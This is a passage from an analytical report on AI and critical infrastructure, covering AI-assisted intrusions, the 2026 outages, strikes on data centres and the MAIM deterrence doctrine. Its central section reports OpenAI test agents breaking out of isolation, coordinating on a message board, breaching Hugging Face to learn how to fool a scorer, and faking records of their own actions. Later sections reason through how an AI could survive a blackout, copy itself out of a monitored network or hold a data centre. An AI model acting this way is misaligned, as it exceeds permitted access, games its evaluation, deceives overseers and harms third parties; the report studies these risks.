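An attacker can find a control system without knowing what it controls. In Mexico, the AI found one. Jay Deen, an analyst at Dragos, told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that it had quickly made sense of an unfamiliar network and picked out the industrial equipment "without prior ICS/OT specific context", meaning that nobody had briefed it on industrial systems. It then began to suggest plausible ways to break in. A human attacker without industrial experience might have overlooked the equipment. But we can't tell from Deen's account whether the AI could have distinguished a harmless pump setting from a dangerous one.

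Evidence on how much of such an attack AI can do comes only from simulations. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, researchers used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, to help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that this took far less time than it would have without Claude. The researchers were experts and had a model of the plant, so the experiment shows that AI saves experts time, but not how much it would help anyone else.

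A plan written by a model may contain mistakes that only an expert would see. A beginner may discover them only when the plant trips an alarm or shuts itself down, as happened to the far better prepared attackers in Saudi Arabia. Most of what an attacker has to understand is also local, such as which pump feeds which district, what the operators would notice, and which valve is stuck. Models can't have learned this from public text and would have to find it in the utility's own files. An intruder in the office network may well be able to read those files, so the barrier is real but probably not permanent.

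### Damage that lasts

No public report up to early December 2026 shows AI completing any step beyond entry at a power or water company in an attack directed by people. None shows it reaching the control systems, using knowledge of the physical process to choose a harmful command, damaging equipment or delaying repairs. The AI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which nobody had ordered them to do, did not go near such equipment either. The public record may be incomplete, because victims rarely publish details and the Swiss and American agencies have withheld the names of the organisations concerned.

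The closest cases to physical tampering were at Swiss shops, where intruders interfered with the refrigeration at a butcher's in Köniz and several branches of the grocery chain Volg in the weeks before the NCSC's warning. Refrigeration systems are simple, and many small businesses leave them reachable from the internet. Blick's *Cyberattacken mit KI* reports that it is unknown whether the intruders used AI.

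BlueDot Impact argues that AI raises the danger mainly through speed. If an attack on a grid takes minutes instead of hours, operators have less time to react and fail-safes have less time to work, and a moment's delay might overload a generator that takes weeks to replace. This seems right about operators but weaker about fail-safes, because protective devices in a power station act automatically within a fraction of a second, much faster than an attack that lasts minutes. To destroy a generator, an attacker also has to defeat those devices, which requires understanding the equipment as well as acting quickly. The Kyiv attackers' software failed at this stage in 2016.

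AI might still help there in a more ordinary way. The attackers at Kyiv and in Saudi Arabia seem to have failed partly because of bugs, and by 2026 AI models were very good at finding bugs. But the models could not practise on real equipment. The makers of Stuxnet had real centrifuges to break, whereas an AI system has at best a simulation, which may leave out details that affect the harm, such as how worn a bearing is. Clara Collier's biologists raised a similar objection when they doubted that anybody could engineer a pandemic without many experiments. The objection is stronger against a single attempt at a decisive attack than against many small attacks, because an attacker who tries a hundred plants can learn from the first ninety, though by then operators across the country would know about the attacks.

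A catastrophe would also require lasting damage at many sites that depend on one another, at nearly the same time. Large power transformers are the usual worry, since they are mostly built to order and a replacement can take more than a year. An attacker with AI could plausibly prepare many sites in parallel. The attackers of Ukraine's grid could not do this on that scale, and hit three companies after most of a year of work. But at each site an attacker with AI would still have to cross into the control systems and learn how the physical equipment works, and so far the only evidence that AI can do either in a real attack is one failed attempt in Monterrey.

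Delaying recovery is the stage with the least evidence. AI could do one part of it, which is disabling the computers that operators rely on. BlueDot Impact mentions a team at New York University that built ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment, which plans and carries out each attack by itself for about 70 cents. That was a laboratory prototype, but ransomware used by criminals has already led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its pipeline as a precaution. The Ukrainian blackout, however, ended because engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and AI systems have no obvious way to stop them. A utility that has got rid of its engineers, or replaced its hand-operated switches with ones that work only from a screen, would find it much harder to recover from the same attack.

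## Intrusions by AI agents that nobody ordered

In the Ukrainian and Mexican attacks, people chose the victims, whether or not AI did some of the work. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody at OpenAI had picked it as a target or knew about the attack. AI companies can reduce the harm people do with AI's help by turning away dangerous customers, but that does nothing to stop an AI system from choosing a victim and attacking it without a human attacker. A takeover would have to begin with something similar.

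Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) compares the breach with the Morris worm, a student's experimental program that spread much faster than he intended in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. OpenAI's agents worked out for themselves whom to attack and why, whereas the worm only repeated the steps its author had written.

### A test with impossible tasks

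OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use only that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking. It ran the agents in closed environments that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

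About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist with hard tasks and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of comparable scale. Both models date from the period when AI progress was fast but not self-sustaining (section 4).

Some of the tasks were impossible, because the weakness in question could not lead to the flag. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). OpenAI's investigation found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other were among those 198. An agent that could solve its task properly had little reason to look for help.

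Agents had been leaving notes for each other since May on an internal OpenAI server that supplied them with software. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over that server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' requests overloaded and crashed the server, and on 5 July staff found that someone had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the weakness the agents had used and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these events among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

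### The breach

OpenAI then started tens of thousands of new agents. On the evening of 8 July, one of them with an impossible task found another place to leave messages and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted there. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices.

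The agents had also got onto the public internet. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and shared them. Early on 11 July the same agent extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face computer. Hundreds of agents then dropped other work to join in, and that afternoon one of them ran its own commands on Hugging Face's machines. About 700 took part in all. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. In less than 13 hours the agents went from controlling one machine to having administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's computer clusters.

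By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also took credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They changed one private code collection, but the change never reached a product. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs and concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. If the agents had altered those, the damage could have spread to many other companies.

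In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also used four accounts on four other online services, one of them as a base for the attack. It found no wider compromise of those services.

At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. We therefore can't tell how much further 700 agents would have got with another week.

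Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but did not know whose it was. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI received an alarm about its agents on 19 July, eight days after they first entered Hugging Face, and by then agents were also taking control of part of OpenAI's research network. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. It told the public on 21 July.

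### What the agents were after

The agents were interested in Hugging Face only because it might help them pass a test. Schneier on Security quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents wanted to steal the solutions, and OpenAI gave the same explanation. METR partly disagrees. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

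OpenAI had not included such a check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated. A large part of the attack was therefore based on a misunderstanding.

METR's version seems better supported, because its researchers could examine the written reasoning of about 1,300 agent runs, whereas Hugging Face could only infer a motive from the outside. But OpenAI set the period that METR could examine and could remove confidential material from the report. There was also far too much to read, so METR relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception by these agents but could not rule it out.

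The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the research to help everyone on the board and because they tended to help their "peers". A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nearly any goal gives an AI system a reason to gather resources (section 3). These agents, whose goal was a mark in a test, collected passwords, other people's computers and hundreds of allies. This is a small example of what Yudkowsky and Soares predict, and it did not take a superintelligence. But the agents showed little of the concern for their own survival that the prediction usually includes. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others.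 When Hugging Face cancelled their access, some noted it on the board and some waited for the access to return.

The breach also bears on Karnofsky's assumption that many AI systems could cooperate against people. About 700 agents did so without any person telling them to. They divided the work and appointed coordinators, and one agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board during its active periods. They also duplicated each other's work and quarrelled. Collier had doubted that all the copies of one model would stay aligned with one another, but these copies cooperated for several days. However, they had similar tasks and the same reason to cheat, and most used a model that OpenAI had trained to collaborate, so their cooperation is only weak evidence that AI systems from rival companies, or agents with different tasks, would join forces.

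Hanson, as discussed in section 2, expects owners to keep control of their AI systems because losing control is expensive. OpenAI had strong reasons to prevent this attack, which embarrassed it worldwide and led it to stop work on the research model, but it failed to do so. On the other hand, the harm was limited, both companies closed the weaknesses, and OpenAI now has a stronger incentive to be careful, which is roughly how Hanson expects people to learn. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

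### Other cases, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had entered the systems of three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anadolu Agency reported that a harmful software package made by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. In June 2026, an AI agent also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but this was not disclosed until September. The eight days that passed before OpenAI received its alarm may be short compared with these delays.

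A list of incidents can't show how often agents behave this way, because it includes only the cases that companies find and choose to disclose. Researchers can measure the rate with tests that count every run. AISI examined 122 runs of cyber tests and found 19 actions that agents had taken on live systems without permission. These occurred in 10 runs, or about 8%, an average of nearly two per affected run.

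AISI also ran a test entirely in simulation, using a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

These figures count completed attacks, so they depend on both willingness and skill, and the newer model isn't necessarily more than four times as inclined to attack. If both models tried the attack in 30% of runs, and Sol failed in four out of five attempts while Astra hardly ever failed, the results would be almost the same as these. The models would then differ only in ability. Older models may have been making the same attempts all along without harming anyone, and gradual progress would be enough to make the attempts succeed.

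### How much the test conditions explain

A sceptic can object that these agents were taking hacking tests with their safeguards off, so their hacking is hardly surprising. OpenAI's experiments support the objection. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. OpenAI also offers customers a check in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen, and this would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

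Those results are preliminary and come from the company with the most to gain from them, but the direction is plausible. Still, a hundredfold reduction could leave many failures when people use agents millions of times a day. If one run in a hundred went wrong without safeguards, one in ten thousand would go wrong with them, or a hundred in every million. Ordinary work would probably produce fewer cases than this, since most tasks can be completed and do not involve hacking.

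The objection also doesn't cover everything that happened, because the trouble started in ordinary training. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to break through the server that supplied its software, but failed. Later that month, in research that OpenAI considers unrelated to the July attack, other agents used exposed credentials to create a data store on Hugging Face and a small program for reaching the internet. The common factor seems to be a task that an agent can't complete by permitted means, together with training that rewards it for finding a way. OpenAI found that some agents had been rewarded during training for exploiting their surroundings, which would have strengthened that behavior.

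The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's cases were intrusions by this report's definitions, and none came close to a catastrophe. OpenAI and METR report no attempt to destroy Hugging Face's data or damage equipment. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI permanently lost control, though agents regained administrator rights over OpenAI's software server on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind. A group of agents that wanted to do lasting harm might have behaved very differently, but these cases give no evidence that any agent wanted to.

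Harm to infrastructure does not require such a wish. The server that failed on 4 July did so because agents pursuing something else sent it too much traffic. If they had been using a computer that a water company needs to monitor its pumps, the operators might have been unable to monitor them for a few hours. Agents cheating on a test have little reason to seek out a water company's systems, but agents that the company employs will have a reason to be there. An agent that a utility uses to reduce its electricity bill already has some of the access that an outside attacker must work for, and may face a target it can't reach by permitted means. It would still need access to critical equipment, and protective devices would have to fail, before many people were harmed.

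### The outages of November 2026

As AI agents become more common, people will also blame them for failures they did not cause. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, several American systems broke down. Microsoft's email and office services were disrupted for almost a day. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights. On 16 November customers of JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, had trouble with payments. Apple and a classified network at the National Security Agency had problems the next day.

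It was natural to suspect that AI had caused the stoppage. The FBI had just warned about ARTEX, and AI agents had broken into several organisations that summer. Sunnucks reports in *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* that the FAA had also brought AI tools into its systems only days before, though the supplier denied that the tools were responsible.

The companies and the FAA later gave ordinary explanations for the outages. Microsoft blamed a software bug dating from July, combined with rerouted traffic and a temporary shortage of server capacity, and said it had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of interference by AI (UA.News, *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17*). The FAA reported excessive network traffic and unstable old telecommunications equipment, and JPMorgan Chase reported a fault in its own software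 (STL.News, *Three Major Outages*, 2026). On 18 November the FBI said it had found no evidence of malicious activity (Williams, *FBI Finds No Cyberattacks Behind Widespread Tech Outages*, 2026).

Not everybody accepted this. In the Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'* (2026), T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, calls pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suggests a shared supplier, update or dependency, such as AI. Coincidence is less improbable than it seems. Suppose that a country has twenty large outages a year, at random times. The chance of three or more in any given five days is about 0.3%, but a year contains 73 such periods, and the chance of that happening in at least one of them is about 18%. After a cluster, reporters also cover smaller failures that they would normally ignore. Twenty is only an assumption, and outages as severe as the FAA's are much rarer, so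 the calculation doesn't prove that the failures were unrelated. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford University, thought a common agent very unlikely but not impossible.

Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate's intelligence committee, also saw no sign of an attack, but he suggested an indirect role for AI, which can find weaknesses in many systems so quickly that organisations rush to install security fixes, often all at once, and strain their systems. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, likewise blamed the repair and upgrading of old systems. If they are right, AI can contribute to outages without breaking into anything. But the causes that Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase named do not obviously fit this explanation. The FAA's may fit better, since officials suspected a newly installed router, though a new router is not necessarily a security fix.

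These ordinary faults did far more damage than any known intrusion by an AI agent had. The transportation secretary put the cost of the FAA's failure in the billions of dollars, according to Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026). Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, concluded that if a tiny human error can cause so much trouble, a deliberate attacker should be able to do so even more easily. He is partly right, because disrupting a fragile system may take fairly little ability. But an attacker also has to find out which small fault will bring the system down, and the organisations themselves did not know until it happened.

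The early reassurances are also provisional, because they came within days, before anyone had finished a full investigation. Hugging Face knew within a week that an AI system had attacked it, but could not identify the system until OpenAI came forward with its own evidence. Agents may also leave false evidence. METR found at least 96 runs, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had faked part of the record of their own actions. The agents were practising ways to deceive the automated scorer, and the fakes METR noticed were small and obvious. Investigators of a future blackout would have to check any logs that an agent could have altered before relying on them.

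## Attacking and protecting data centres

AI systems run in data centres, large buildings full of servers that also hold much of the world's email, payments and business records. An AI system might therefore attack data centres, but it also needs them to keep running. Three countries attacked data centres in 2026, so there is now evidence of what it takes to disable one and how long the damage lasts.

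### What a data centre depends on

A data centre needs grid power, cooling and network links. Mint's *Decoded* notes that damage to the power distribution or the cooling can disable one even if every server survives. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so they have to shut down within minutes if the cooling stops. In November 2025 an accidental cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago halted trading on CME, a large derivatives exchange, for about ten hours. Data centres for AI also need large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make.

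Data centre operators keep backup equipment in case of failures. If grid power fails, batteries run the servers for the few minutes that diesel generators need to start, and the generators typically have fuel for a day or two. Cloud companies also group their buildings into availability zones with separate power and network links, so that customers can keep copies of their data in more than one zone.

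Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of a long failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two zones fail in the same year is about 3 × 0.01² = 0.03%, or less than once in 3,000 years. But an attacker who can hit one zone can usually hit its neighbours, so in a war the chance of losing two may be almost as high as the chance of losing one.

Redundancy protects a bank better than an AI company. A bank can restore its records on a modest number of servers in another country, but training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips working together, and nobody keeps a second set idle. If an AI company has stored a copy of its model elsewhere, an attack won't erase its work, but training will stop until the company finds enough chips.

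### Drone and missile strikes in 2026

The confirmed strikes are recent. RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»*, a Russian-language account of attacks on Ukrainian data centres, mentions a missile that destroyed a government backup site in Kyiv in February 2022. The next attack it lists was in July 2026.

In early March 2026, Iran attacked sites of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in retaliation for a US-Israeli military campaign. According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported failures in banking and payments. The strikes started fires, the authorities cut the power, and water used to put out the fires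 did further damage.

In September Russia began repeatedly striking data centres in Kyiv. About 100,000 households there had internet problems after the attack of 23 September, and several television channels later went off the air. Ukraine retaliated, and the Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* counts five strikes between 8 and 18 October, on three data centres belonging to the internet company Yandex, one belonging to the social media company VK, and one that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

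| Owner | Struck in 2026 | What happened to the service | Data lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Bahrain | March | Completely offline from April; only five services restored by September | Everything stored only there |
| AWS, UAE | March | Still mostly offline after six months | Everything stored only in one of three zones |
| MiroHost, Kyiv | 23 September | About one customer in 20 affected | Not reported |
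| Cosmonova, Kyiv | 25 September | Data centre closed permanently | Not reported |
| Yandex, Russia | October | Key services back by the end of the month | 2.84% of cloud customers' data |

AWS and Yandex have admitted most of these losses. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes AWS's updates of 15 September, in which the company said the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its redundancy could withstand. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) gives Yandex's explanation that the equipment was too badly damaged and the affected customers had no backups on its platform.

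In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, but nobody could verify this independently (Altawell, 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Any strike would have hit a cloud region that had been offline since April.

The length of an outage depended mostly on whether the owner had spare capacity that the attacker couldn't reach. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* reports that MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, lost its whole Kyiv data centre but kept most customers online with computing power it had reserved in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Yandex had less backup capacity. A former head of its Ukrainian business told the Kyiv Independent that about 80% of Russia's data centres are in or around Moscow, while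 a representative of a Ukrainian internet exchange thought Russia would need to strike a hundred sites continuously to be effective. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* reports that much of Ukraine's digital infrastructure runs on AWS, which can move it to other countries, whereas Russia has cut itself off from Western services.

Yandex still recovered much sooner than AWS. It built a new zone in 13 days, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Outsiders had expected it to take longer. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) had cited an industry source who said replacement equipment might take six months to arrive.

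It is less clear what happened to Yandex's three supercomputers, which train its AI models. Computing specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought soot had probably damaged them, and that replacing their Nvidia chips could take years. Eleven days later Yandex said that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them somewhere safer. Yandex has an obvious interest in saying so, but even its statement, reported in The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026), implies that the machines were not yet running again on 26 October, more than two weeks after the first strike.

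The strikes were expensive and disruptive but fell far short of a catastrophe, though the loss of a large AI site could be one. According to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, each gigawatt of AI data centre costs at least 50 billion dollars, and the UAE has announced a five-gigawatt complex. Destroying all of it would cause at least 250 billion dollars of damage, enough to count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Most of the complex is still only planned, and a few drones would not destroy a site that large.

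None of these attacks needed advanced AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes data centres as big and immobile, and therefore hard to defend. A state with long-range drones can already disable one for months, so how much AI progress an attack requires matters only for attackers without such weapons.

### Saboteurs and intruders

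Saboteurs could attack a data centre or the power lines that supply it. In April 2013, gunmen near San Jose, California, cut telephone cables and then shot at the Metcalf electricity substation, which supplies Silicon Valley. They damaged 17 transformers, but the utility rerouted power and avoided a blackout. Most security standards for data centres focus on keeping people out, so equipment outside the walls may be easier to damage than the servers. An analyst at the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, told Stokel-Walker that operators could build protective screens around generators and ventilation units. AI could help saboteurs choose a target and plan the attack, but somebody would still have to go there and risk arrest.

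Intruders could attack a data centre remotely through the computers that control its power and cooling. They would go through the same stages as an attacker of a power company (section 5). If they switched off the cooling, the servers would shut down when they got too hot and staff could restart the cooling by hand, so the result would probably resemble the ten-hour stoppage at CME. To destroy the chips, the intruders would have to defeat those protections too. There is no well-documented case of intruders doing this to a large data centre.

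AI therefore helps most with the kind of attack that does the least damage at each site. An intruder might make up for this by attacking many data centres at once, so that customers could not move from one to another. This would be easier if several cloud companies used the same cooling controller.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might also attack data centres to stop a rival from building a dangerous AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

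Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. The rival may lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or it may keep control and gain what they call a strategic monopoly on power, leaving other states at its mercy. Either danger gives other states a reason to sabotage the project, which they think is relatively easy to do. Sabotage could escalate from covert operations that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Since every state knows this, none should dare to bid openly for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, though they say that keeping it stable would take care.

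The 2026 strikes support the claim that data centres are easy to damage. But the attackers were already at war or retaliating, and were not trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. The strikes also show that a country's ability to retaliate does not always deter attacks on it. A pro-war Russian blogger quoted by the Kyiv Independent said that both sides had informally treated data centres as off limits. Russia attacked anyway, and lost services of its own within weeks.

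One objection to MAIM is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. Under gradual progress, each model is only slightly better than the last, and a government that would not risk a war over any single step may never act. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree on clearly communicated escalation ladders and give each other some insight into their data centres. That would help, but a company can improve its algorithms without building anything that inspectors or satellites would detect.

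Another objection is that sabotage only delays AI development. A state can copy its models, spread its chips over many sites or put them underground, as officials in the UAE have suggested doing. Iraq responded to Israel's 1981 bombing of its Osirak reactor by expanding a secret nuclear programme. A defender of MAIM can reply that the damage need not be permanent for the threat to work. The prospect of losing a 50-billion-dollar site for six months would deter many governments, particularly if the attacker could strike again. Underground sites are also more expensive and still need power and cooling from the surface.

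A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres may also be hard to believe, because the response could be nuclear war. Hendrycks and his co-authors would put data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Covert cyberattacks carry less risk of nuclear war, which is one reason to start with them, but they are hard to use as threats. If a state reveals how it would sabotage a training run, its rival can fix the weakness, and if it keeps the method secret, the rival may not know it is at risk.

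The motive to attack may be weaker than MAIM assumes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that a one-week lead in building superintelligence would not automatically make the United States supreme (section 2). If China accepted this argument, it would have less reason to attack.

A sudden take-off leaves rivals less time for sabotage. They must detect a bid, decide what to do and carry out the attack between the first recognisable sign of the bid and the point when nobody can stop the leader. Suppose they need three months. If the take-off lasts two years, they have 21 months to spare, but if it lasts three weeks, it is over about ten weeks before they can attack. A government that expected a fast take-off would have to strike before it began, on suspicion alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise the temptation to act before the chance is gone, and mention Bertrand Russell,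 who in the 1940s suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had nuclear weapons.

MAIM thus seems to work best when progress is abrupt enough for rivals to recognise a bid for AI dominance but slow enough for them to respond. It could also lead to large-scale harm without a take-off. Even if AI were improving slowly, a government that wrongly believed a rival was about to start an intelligence explosion might bomb the rival's data centres and the power stations that supply them, and the rival might retaliate.

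### Could an AI system afford to crash the grid?

An AI system that attacked the grid might cut off its own electricity. In an online discussion of AI takeover, one participant argued that an AI could not simply kill everyone, because power and other infrastructure would soon fail and the AI would stop running. He said it would first need people, robots or more exotic technology to maintain its machines. He thought the minimum was probably a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots with human-level skills.

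Another participant replied that the electricity would last longer than that. He said solar panels would keep working, and hydroelectric and nuclear plants could run for weeks or months without people. An AI could also prepare by stockpiling energy or building its own power supply. He gave the example of a data centre that Amazon had bought next to a nuclear plant, and asked why an AI there would care about the rest of the American grid. He added that the AI would not need to make new chips for a long time, since it would inherit all the existing ones, and that it would need only one working site to start from. The first participant conceded that the power might last for months, but still thought an AI would struggle to survive for more than a few years and eventually make new chips, even if it controlled ten thousand of today's robots.

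The claim about nuclear plants seems too optimistic, at least if the AI has crashed the grid. Most reactors shut down automatically when they lose their grid connection, partly because they rely on outside power for their own cooling. The AI could stockpile fuel, but the amount it needs depends on how much computing it runs. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so a data centre using 100 megawatts would burn about 600,000 litres a day, or 18 million litres a month, and somebody would notice the tankers delivering it. A one-megawatt data centre would need only 6,000 litres a day, or a solar farm of about five megawatts with batteries. It could run about 700 modern AI chips, at around 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, and a human-level system needs 10^14 as Karnofsky assumes, the chips could run about 7,000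 copies of that system.

An AI system that only wanted to survive a blackout might manage with a small site, while one that wanted to keep hundreds of millions of copies running would depend on the grid and the people who repair it. That dependence gives the larger system a reason to put off any attack on people until it has robots, but it doesn't rule out a catastrophe. A system with copies in several countries could black out one country and lose little, and in a shorter blackout an ordinary generator would keep its data centre running as long as fuel kept arriving.

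The argument also applies only to a system that wants to survive and plans ahead. One participant in the discussion pointed out that an AI with a badly specified goal might not care whether it survived. The agents in the Hugging Face attack showed little concern for their own survival, and other agents crashed the OpenAI server they were using to exchange messages. People who use AI to attack a grid have their own generators, governments and motives, so the AI's dependence on electricity would not restrain them either.

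A system that did want to protect its own data centres might attack only its rivals' data centres. This takes more precision than causing a blackout, because rival companies often rent space in the same regions, sometimes in the same buildings, and draw on the same grid. Attacking the cooling controls of particular buildings would mostly avoid this problem, but the attacker would need to know which chips ran which company's models, and the rival could move its work elsewhere if it had spare capacity. The attack would also have to be hard to trace, since people could respond by switching the attacker off.

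### Protecting data centres for people, and from them

People may order an AI system to protect a data centre, and today's technology can already do much of that work. According to Stokel-Walker, operators can combine radar, cameras and radio sensors to detect approaching drones, and an AI system could monitor all of them at once, along with the temperature of the servers. Stopping a drone is harder, because aviation law usually forbids companies to jam drones or shoot them down without official permission, and some newer drones send no radio signals to jam. Even a national air defence may not stop every attack. Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles towards the UAE, and some reached the data centres.

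An AI system would need much more to protect a data centre against people than to attack one. It might keep administrators out of the software for a while, as the agents at OpenAI did when they regained control of a server that staff had rebuilt. But a technician can still open a circuit breaker or stop the fuel deliveries, and a government can send soldiers. To prevent this, the AI would need robots, weapons or people willing to fight for it, and it could not get these by reasoning alone.

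An AI could avoid having to defend a data centre by copying itself elsewhere, just as MiroHost kept its customers online without defending its building. It would have to get a large model out of a monitored network and then rent or steal enough chips to run it, without anyone noticing either step. This seems much easier than holding a building against an army, and it requires computer skills, which AI systems have been gaining faster than other skills.

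People could also give an AI system control of a data centre's physical equipment. An operator worried about drones might let the system control the locks, the generators and eventually the interceptors, because people react too slowly. If the system's aims differed from the operator's, it could then use this equipment against its owners without any further ability. The operator could have handed over control one piece of equipment at a time.

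## Whether defenders keep pace when progress is gradual

Many of the attackers described so far got in through weaknesses that someone could have fixed beforehand, such as a guessable password or a known software flaw. Gradual progress gives defenders time to fix these weaknesses before AI makes them easy to exploit. Some writers are confident that defenders will use that time well, although the most prominent of them became less sure during 2026.

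### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for ordinary defences in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity, which changed the world over decades while people and institutions adapted. They reject fast take-off scenarios, but their argument doesn't depend on AI research being slow. Even if laboratories improved their methods arbitrarily quickly, companies would still need time to turn the methods into products and reorganise their work around them. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

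Organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures to keep AI systems away from consequential decisions until the systems have proved reliable in less important ones.

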